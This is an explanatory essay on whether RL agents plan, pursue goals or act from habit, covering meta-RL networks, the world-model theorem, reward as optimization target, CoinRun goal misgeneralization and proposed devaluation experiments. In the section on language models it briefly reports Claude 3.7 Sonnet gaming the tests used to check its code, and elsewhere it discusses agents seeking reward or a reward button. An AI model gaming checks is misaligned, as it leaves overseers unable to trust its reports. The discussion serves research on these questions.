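In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang et al. (2018) used a model-free algorithm to train a recurrent network on a long series of related tasks. The network received its latest action and reward as input, along with its current observation. In the simplest task, it chose between two options whose chances of giving a reward changed with each new game. To do well, it had to learn during each game which option was better.

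After training, the researchers froze the weights and gave the network new games. The network tried both options and gradually settled on the better one, so it must have learned through changes in its activity.

The two kinds of learning can have very different learning rates. In another task, the reward probabilities were sometimes stable and sometimes changed quickly. Like people, the frozen network adjusted more to each result when the probabilities were changing quickly. The learning rates that described its choices were thousands of times larger than the 0.00005 used to train its weights.

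Wang and colleagues then tested eight networks on the two-step task, again with frozen weights. After a reward that followed a rare transition, the networks tended to switch to the other first-stage option, as a model-based learner would. The researchers also compared one network's reward prediction errors with those that model-based and model-free learners would have. Model-based errors accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's errors, and model-free errors accounted for almost none.

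Wang and colleagues propose that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex by a model-free rule, and that activity in the prefrontal cortex then carries out a faster kind of learning. Dopamine neurons receive predictions from the prefrontal cortex, so their prediction errors can look model-based even though they drive model-free learning. This would explain the mixed signal that Daw and colleagues found in the ventral striatum without requiring two initially separate learners.

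*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes an experiment that supports this division. In a task where the better option kept changing, learning across sessions depended on changes to connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, while learning within a session depended on ongoing activity there.

Training does not always produce a fast learner, though. In one of Wang and colleagues' simulations, which was based on a classic experiment with monkeys, networks had to learn which of two unfamiliar pictures brought a reward. Only 14 of the 50 networks could do this after a single trial with each new pair.

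### Did the network plan its choices?

A model-based pattern on the two-step task doesn't prove that a person or a network is planning. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), which reported an earlier version of the result, acknowledged this and cited Akam and colleagues' criticism.

In that earlier version, option A led to state X 75% of the time and to state Y otherwise, while option B did the reverse. One state gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. The better state changed from game to game, but the transition probabilities stayed the same.

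Suppose the network begins a game with no idea which state is better. It chooses A, reaches Y through a rare transition and wins. The probability that Y is the better state is now 0.9. A planner could use this to calculate that Y will pay with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and X with a probability of 0.18. It would then work out the values of the two options:

Q(A) = 0.75 × 0.18 + 0.25 × 0.82 = 0.34

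Q(B) = 0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.66

It would therefore switch to B. But the learner that Akam and colleagues described would also switch, because it estimates which state is better and has a fixed response for each state. Model-free training could teach a network the rule "if Y is probably better, choose B" because B earned more whenever Y was the better state.

In the 2018 study, the frozen networks' choices also reflected trials before the most recent one. This is evidence against Akam and colleagues' simpler rule, which uses only the most recent trial, but not against inference followed by a fixed response.

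Li and Mattar (2022) compared these explanations in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?* They trained recurrent networks on the task and fitted several kinds of model to the networks' choices. Models of planning and of inference about the hidden state fitted best overall, but only the inference model matched the networks' choice probabilities from trial to trial. With more training, the networks' activity resembled this kind of inference more closely.

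*What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) reached a similar conclusion in a different way. It treats each new task as a situation the agent can only partly observe, and interprets the network's activity as a belief about which task the agent is facing. On this account, the model-based behaviour comes from updating that belief. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' network worked similarly.

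A further test would be to look for a prediction of the next state before each choice and then alter that prediction, as Bush and colleagues did with routes in Sokoban. This would be more informative than swapping the transitions so that A mostly leads to Y, because a frozen planner could fail that test, just as it could fail a devaluation test.

Recurrent networks can probably do more than the two-step results show. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* describes a later extension of Wang and colleagues' model in which the network uses a learned model of the environment to imagine experience, and its activity then changes its policy. This is like Dyna, except that the weights stay the same. The designers set up the network to learn a world model, so it is weaker evidence about what model-free training produces by itself.

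### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

The experiments show that model-free training can produce a partial world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that sufficiently general agents must have one. They were responding to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that intelligent behaviour can arise from interacting with the world without building a representation of it.

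The theorem concerns agents that receive a goal as input and choose actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of parts, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. The number of parts in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, n. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 90% as often.

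The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities, and that every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and does not choose actions at random.

Under these conditions, someone who can give the agent goals and watch its actions can estimate every transition probability. The error is at most

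√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a lever delivers a pellet 70% of the time, and an observer wants to discover this probability. The observer gives the agent a goal it can achieve either by starting with one action and then getting at most k pellets from ten presses, or by starting with another action and then getting more than k. A capable agent will usually choose the likelier way, so its first action shows which outcome is more likely.

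| k | Chance of at most k pellets | Chance of more than k pellets | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than k |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than k |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most k |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most k |

The best bet changes between 6 and 7 pellets out of ten, so the observer can infer that the probability is near 0.7. More presses would give a more precise estimate.

The guarantee is loose unless the agent can handle very long goals. The goal with ten presses has a depth of 21, because it specifies the first action and then each press and its result. With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.15 at that depth, 0.05 at a depth of 201, and 0.015 at a depth of 2,001.

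Richens and colleagues also proved that the result doesn't extend to agents that optimize only for the immediate outcome of their next action. Roughly, such an agent's choices can show which action is more likely to work, but not how likely either one is to work.

In simulations with 20 states and 5 actions, the method worked better than the theorem guarantees. It recovered fairly accurate transition probabilities even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The average error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

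Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and cannot see everything, and reduced the range of goals they must achieve. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires δ below one half and gives a less accurate estimate. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) proved a related result for agents that see only part of their environment, provided the observer can keep restarting that environment.

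### Containing a model and planning with it

The main difficulty is what "contain" means. An agent that had memorised the right first action for every value of k in the lever bets would only be looking up answers, but an observer could still work out the pellet probability from them. Under the theorem, this agent would contain a world model even though it never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

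The theorem appeared in the conference proceedings under the title *General agents need world models*. "Contain" seems more accurate than "need", which suggests that the agent relies on the model when it acts. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many different things, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. Showing that an agent has a world model in this broad sense does little to distinguish an agent that plans from one that acts from habit.

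The theorem also does not cover many deep RL agents. An agent trained to get a high score in one game does not receive new goals and may be useless at anything else. The bets in the proof are unusual tasks, since they require the agent to return to the same state repeatedly and obtain a certain number of results. The theorem therefore does not explain why the Sokoban networks learned part of a transition model.

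Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents and that this removes a key reason for using model-free methods. The first claim is true if a model-free agent means one whose policy encodes no model. But the theorem does not restrict how an agent learns, so designers could still use model-free training and let the network learn whatever model the task requires, as happened on a small scale in Sokoban.

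### Language models

The same questions apply to language models, but it is harder to tell which part of their training produced a given behavior. In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, showed signs of model-based learning on a two-step task. Its weights were frozen, so like Wang and colleagues' networks it could adapt only by processing earlier trials, which it received as text. It too may therefore have been making an inference and then giving a fixed response. GPT-3 might also have read about the task during training. In any case, it learned its abilities mainly by predicting text, so the result is not good evidence about what model-free RL produces.

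Models trained by RL to reason before answering are more relevant. Bush and colleagues compare their Sokoban agent with DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 language model that learned to reason mainly through RL. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes writes that a step was wrong and tries another approach, much as the Sokoban agent drops a blocked route. Writing out possible steps and checking them would meet Bush and colleagues' first two requirements if the text reflects how the model reaches its answer. The third would require evidence that changing the written plan changes the answer. Even then, the model might have learned to plan from the text it was trained on before RL.

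There is also evidence of planning that a model does not write out. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing rhyming poetry, represented possible rhyming words before starting a line, and that changing these representations changed the line. This result resembles the Sokoban interventions but concerns only a few words of verse. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such explanations of language models apply only to the prompts researchers examined, whereas an analysis of the weights applies to every input. They consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents that appear to reason are internally optimising for a goal.

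## Comparing the behaviour of trained agents with human learning

A model-free algorithm can produce a network that plans, so knowing the algorithm is not enough to tell whether an agent acts from habit. The algorithm may still matter for interpreting what the agent does. There is a good argument against assuming that a model-free agent wants reward because it was trained with reward. The assumption is easy to make, just as observers usually assume that someone who works for money wants the money.

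### What reward does to a network

In a policy-gradient update, reward affects only the size and direction of the change to the weights. The simulated rat that learned this way had two weights, neither of which represented reward or food. Once those weights were frozen, the rat would keep pressing as before even if its designers stopped calculating rewards.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, develops this point in *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay from 2022. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward, and he argues that RL will not generally produce such agents. In his example, a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press makes the robot's recent actions more likely in similar situations, and so strengthens the processing behind them, such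 as recognising trash and reaching for it. Suppose the robot later works out that the button causes these changes. Its training has never strengthened decisions aimed at the button, so Turner sees no reason why it should try to seize it. (If the robot pressed the button by accident early in training, it would become more likely to press it again, so he advises keeping the button out of reach.)

One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, and so should select agents that want it. Turner replies that evolution selected people for genetic fitness, yet most people do not pursue it. Training also favours seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot's target is the only red object it ever encounters, training favours seeking red objects just as strongly as seeking reward.

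The argument does not cover all RL algorithms. Turner added a note in 2023 that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a 2024 forum question, cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of other RL algorithms. A clear example is MuZero, which searches for moves with a high predicted reward.

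Language models are a harder case because they are trained on text about reward before RL begins. A model might therefore already reason about what will score well, and RL could then strengthen that reasoning. Turner said in the essay that he had not analysed this case, and he has since said he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. Olli Järviniemi, in a review posted below the essay, cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that gamed the tests used to check its code. But such a model might have the goal of passing the tests rather than getting reward, and either goal would produce the same code.

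Varied training may make reward-seeking more likely. If an agent practises a hundred tasks equally often, a routine that works for only one gets a hundredth of the practice, while reasoning about how to earn reward could be useful in all of them. *Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, reaches this conclusion in a simple mathematical model, but the conclusion remains a hypothesis about real systems.

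Turner's view of reward is close to Thorndike's view of satisfaction, which strengthens a bond and then has no further role. Model-free agents may still have more than habits, because reward can also strengthen the processing that makes plans. Turner asks whether an agent pursues reward, but Dickinson's criteria for goal-directed behaviour test whether it pursues an outcome. A rat that presses a lever because it wants a pellet is therefore goal-directed, even if it doesn't care about its own prediction errors.

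### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known test case uses CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels with PPO, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

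Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with an agent that had trained for 200 million steps. It collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels. A program that chose at random among three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%, by bumping into it. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

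In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent had no reason to prefer the coin to the end. Langosco and colleagues' agents did much better when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level learned to find them anywhere.

There are at least three ways to interpret the original agents. They may have had a habit of running and jumping to the right, triggered by the sight of a level. They may have had a different goal, reaching the end of the level, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes them. Or they may have been looking for whatever brings reward but misread the cue, recognising it by the wall that always stood beside the coin.

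Moving the coin can't settle this in the way devaluation might, because it left the coin's value unchanged. An agent pursuing the coin would have had the same goal as before and needed only a new route to it.

Langosco and colleagues also showed the agent's value network 950 images from different parts of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The value network gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. This is possible because PPO uses the value network for training and not for choosing actions. The result counts against the idea that the policy had the wall as its goal. It fits a habit of moving right, or a goal of getting as far right as possible.

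Later evidence suggests that the policy barely represented the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained helper networks to determine when a CoinRun agent should hand control to an expert. A helper given the screen image handed control to the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when it wasn't. A helper given only the activity in a late layer of the agent's network did so 6.1% of the time with a coin visible and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. They conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, and an earlier layer might still contain information about it.

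The agent was most uncertain about what to do at the end wall. Trinh and colleagues suggest that it may have realised that the coin was missing. A simpler explanation is that it had little experience of standing there, because training levels ended as soon as it reached the coin beside the wall.

### Separating habit, goal and cue

Two changes to the levels would help to separate the three interpretations.

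| Change | Habit of moving right | Goal of reaching the end | End wall mistaken for a sign of the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The route to the end begins by going left | Pushes right and gets stuck | Takes the detour | Takes the detour |
| A copy of the end wall stands on a side path | Passes it | Passes it | Goes to it |

The agent would first have to learn to move left in some other game, because otherwise getting stuck might show only that it lacked the skill. Even an agent that took the detour might not be goal-directed in Dickinson's sense. To test this, the experimenters would need to make the end of the level worthless and see whether the agent stopped going there.

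Langosco and colleagues identify goals differently, by comparing how probable a path would be for an agent pursuing some reward with how probable it would be for a program following fixed rules. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability above 99.9% that an agent walking to its target's old location was pursuing a goal, and 7% for an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck. The method is useful for separating competent from incompetent behaviour, but it won't identify a habit, because a rat that presses a lever out of habit also behaves as if its goal were to press the lever.

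Other agents have behaved in a more mixed way. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tested one of these agents in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, including the distance from the choice point to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy.

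Mini and colleagues found that the activity of 11 of the 128 channels in one layer of this network tracked the cheese's location. When they replaced that activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the choice point changed in 40% of 200 mazes. The move changed in 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Changing one of the layer's 32,768 activations could send the agent to a different part of the maze. The agent's behaviour therefore depended partly on the location of the outcome and partly on a tendency to go to a familiar place.

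It is less clear whether the agent planned a route to the cheese. Cheese that was closer in a straight line attracted it more, even with a wall in the way and after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. This resembles a rat's attraction to a place where it expects food.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such agents have consistent preferences. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, then gave each a choice between pairs of objects, including unfamiliar ones. They scored each object so that

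P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(score of A − score of B)])

If A scores one point more than B, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time. If B also scores one point more than C, the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted which object was chosen more often in 90% of the remaining pairs, although nothing in training required the agents' choices to be consistent.

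A general habit of moving in one direction could not produce this ranking, but a simple attraction to certain shapes and colours could. The result therefore supports the explanation that the agent has a different goal about as well as the explanation that it misread a cue. Brown and Young explain the result using a few learned quantities that change with reward, an idea they took from theories of associative learning in animals.

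Some recent failures look much more like habits or misread cues. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a readable set of if-then rules. It learned to reach a goal that was always in the same corner and got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), language-model agents learned to search the web for factual questions and to run code for mathematics. The factual questions always came with a particular formatting cue. When the researchers added this cue to a mathematics question, the agents searched the web instead of running code.

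An agent's own behaviour can also create misleading cues, a problem that Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, calls policy confounding. If an agent always takes the same path, anything it usually sees on the way can seem to predict reward, although the connection may disappear elsewhere. Suau found that training with advantages, as PPO does, reduces this problem. Such training could not have helped the CoinRun agents, because the designers had created the misleading connection in that case.

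### Planning towards something no longer worth having

The Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied planned how to reach the outcome its designers intended. That doesn't make it goal-directed, because an agent can predict where its moves will lead without evaluating whether the outcome is still valuable.

Their network receives seven numbers for each square of the board, none of which represents the value of solving the puzzle. If the designers decided that pushing boxes onto targets was now harmful, the frozen network would keep finding routes as skilfully as before, because nothing it can observe would have changed. It would fail a devaluation test, but calling its behaviour a habit would overlook the planning.

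*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws a related distinction between how competently an agent reaches its targets and whether those targets are valid, and the two can vary separately.

| | Adjusts when the outcome loses its worth | Carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Plans before acting | A planner that has learned the new worth | The frozen Sokoban network |
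| Does not plan before acting | A Dyna agent that has had time to replay | A learner with old cached values |

Rats have an advantage over most trained agents in these tests because a rat that eats its fill gets signals from its body that it has had enough. A frozen network gets no such signals unless its designers supply them as input. Even rats sometimes have to learn about a change in value, as thirsty rats did with sucrose, and researchers had to tell people about the change in the experiment with diamonds and gold.

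A network with frozen weights can still adjust its behaviour if its inputs contain the new information. The network in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this when a game rejects one of its moves.

A fair devaluation test would therefore give the agent a way to learn about the change. For example, designers could add an input that shows how much the agent currently "needs" each kind of object, and train the agent to use it in several games. In CoinRun, they would keep the need for coins high throughout training and lower it only for the test. Otherwise, the agent could learn a separate response for each level of need, just as a model-free rat can learn separate values for pressing a lever when hungry and when full.

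### Learning speed and what people already know

People also learn many tasks from far less experience than these agents. In the 2015 version of their Atari work, Mnih and colleagues trained each agent on about 38 days of play. The professional tester they compared the agents with had practised each game for about two hours, so each agent had more than 450 times as much experience. The agents reached at least 75% of the tester's score in 29 of 49 games.

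But the tester already knew that ladders are for climbing, that keys open doors and that an object usually keeps existing when it moves. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such knowledge helps. People took about two minutes to finish a simple platform game, but about twenty when the researchers redrew it so that players could no longer recognise objects or tell how to use them. Disguising the objects affected an RL agent much less, because it had no such prior knowledge.

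Prior knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The agent in that study needed millions of actions, far more than people needed even in the disguised game. However, the players still knew how video games generally work and could reason about what to try next, so the disguise removed only part of their advantage.

Later agents needed far less play to learn. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Ye, Liu and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, which builds on MuZero. After two hours of play per game, its mean score across 26 games was 194% of the human score, and its median was 109%. Two years later, *Bigger, Better, Faster*, by Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, described an agent that used a form of Q-learning and reached roughly human-level scores with the same amount of play. That agent reuses each experience many times. It also learns to predict its own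 future internal activity, so part of its efficiency may come from learning something like a world model.

As of 2026, learning speed depends heavily on the method. Agents designed for efficiency can match people who have practised an Atari game for two hours, although the agents do far more computation on each experience. Ordinary PPO is still slow. Brown and Young trained each of their agents for 3 million steps to reach a single object in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. No maze lasted more than 200 steps, so every agent saw at least 15,000 mazes. Slow learning is common in model-free training, but it does not reliably distinguish model-free agents from others, or agents from people.

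### Training as evolution, development or practice

Comparing the whole of an agent's training with two hours of a person's practice may be misleading. A network that starts with random weights has to learn to see, move and recognise objects during training, as well as to play the game. People can already do the first three before they pick up a controller, thanks to evolution and childhood.

In Wang and colleagues' work, slow changes to the weights produced a network that could learn quickly through its activity, much as evolution produced animals that can learn within a lifetime. If the comparison holds, a person's practice corresponds to what the network does after its weights are frozen. Langosco and colleagues, like Turner, extend the analogy to goals. People tend to pursue aims simpler than having more descendants, such as food and love, that used to lead to the same result.

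If PPO training resembles evolution, the CoinRun agent's tendency to run right is more like an instinct than like an overtrained lever press. Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, crawl towards the brightest horizon, which leads them to the sea on a dark beach but can lead them to street lamps near a town. This is not a habit, because the hatchlings have never practised it.

Evolution, however, does not adjust an individual animal in response to its successes and failures, whereas PPO does something similar to a single network. In this respect, training resembles individual learning. Brown and Young prefer to compare training with development. When they trained agents to seek one object and then another, the agents kept some of their preference for the first object's features, even if the second object shared none of them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued that feature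 more and learned less about what was new in the second object. Reversing the order of training could change the agents' final preferences considerably.

These differences make "overtraining" hard to define for an agent. A network may need millions of steps just to learn its task, and its designers usually keep training it as long as its score improves. Comparing brief with extensive training is therefore meaningful only if the briefly trained agent has also mastered the task.

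### Schulz and Scheuber's three criteria

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) set out what is needed to show that a machine shares a process with people. The paper is about psychiatry and uses compulsive behaviour as its example, but the same reasoning applies to habits in general.

They propose three criteria. The cause criterion is that the machine's history changed it, which researchers can test by comparing it with an otherwise identical copy that lacks this history. The alternatives criterion is that nothing other than a process shared with people could explain the change. The correspondence criterion is that the change fits one theory of the human process better than its rivals. Most of the experiments on trained agents described so far would fail the correspondence criterion as evidence about human habits, because their designers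 did not set out to compare theories of human behaviour.

Schulz and Scheuber applied the criteria to 43 studies that either described machines in psychiatric terms or produced a comparable change in a machine. Eleven met the cause criterion fully and 25 partly. No study of a machine trained on text ruled out that the machine was just continuing a familiar kind of text. Only three studies compared a psychiatric theory with its rivals, and none was conclusive. Two language models assigned the ratings, and no person checked them. The models agreed on the overall classification of 41 studies but less well on the alternatives criterion.

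One proposed experiment would use reward to train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy extensively. The researchers would then devalue the outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling both copies that the outcome is worthless, and test them without feedback. Two theories of compulsive behaviour predict different results if the agent keeps working for the devalued outcome.

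| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Excessive habit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief and extensive training | Both copies carry on | Only the extensively trained copy carries on |
| Ask which response earns which outcome | Knowledge is poor | Knowledge is intact |
| Silence the pathway from cue to response | Agent still carries on | Agent stops |

The design improves on most human experiments because it would measure knowledge and intervene on the habit itself. Its weak point is the devaluation phase, because the agent may not register the lower reward. Such an agent would keep responding after both brief and extensive training while still knowing which response earns which outcome, a combination that fits neither theory. The LoCA tests showed that even agents with world models can fail to register a change in reward. It would help to check first that the agent avoids the worthless outcome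 when offered a direct choice, as Johri and colleagues did with coins.

The experiment also would not show what a habit consists of. Schulz and Scheuber left out the theory that repetition alone strengthens habits because it makes the same predictions for this experiment as other theories of excessive habit.

### Why text about habits gets in the way

Language models raise a further problem because their training text includes descriptions of these experiments, such as textbook accounts of overtrained rats that keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. A model whose input shows that it has made the same response 500 times might continue because such accounts usually do. It might equally stop because its training text also describes people who behave sensibly. Neither result would show whether practice had created a habit in the model.

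Schulz and Scheuber suggest having language models from other developers predict the result beforehand. If the predictions are correct, the experiment cannot distinguish a habit from a continuation of familiar text. Schulz and Scheuber tried this on a study in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, and lower again after a relaxation text. Three models from other developers, which were unfamiliar with the study according to their own output, predicted the direction and size of both changes for a person who had read the same texts.

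When training has changed a model's weights, there is no text for the other models to read. Schulz and Scheuber would instead describe the training history to a copy of the model from before the training. If this "told copy" also kept responding for the devalued outcome, the description alone would be enough to explain the behaviour. If it stopped while the trained copy kept responding, that would be some evidence that practice mattered, although a model may use a description less effectively than it uses training.

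Silencing the pathway from cue to response avoids much of this difficulty, because the agent receives the same input before and after, so differences in the text cannot explain a change in its behaviour. Such a pathway is hard to find because current language models rarely have separate parts for habits and goals. Nobody had run the experiment when Schulz and Scheuber proposed it. A small agent not trained on text may be a better place to start, since Taufeeque and colleagues have shown in Sokoban that researchers can find the channels that carry a network's plans and erase their contents.
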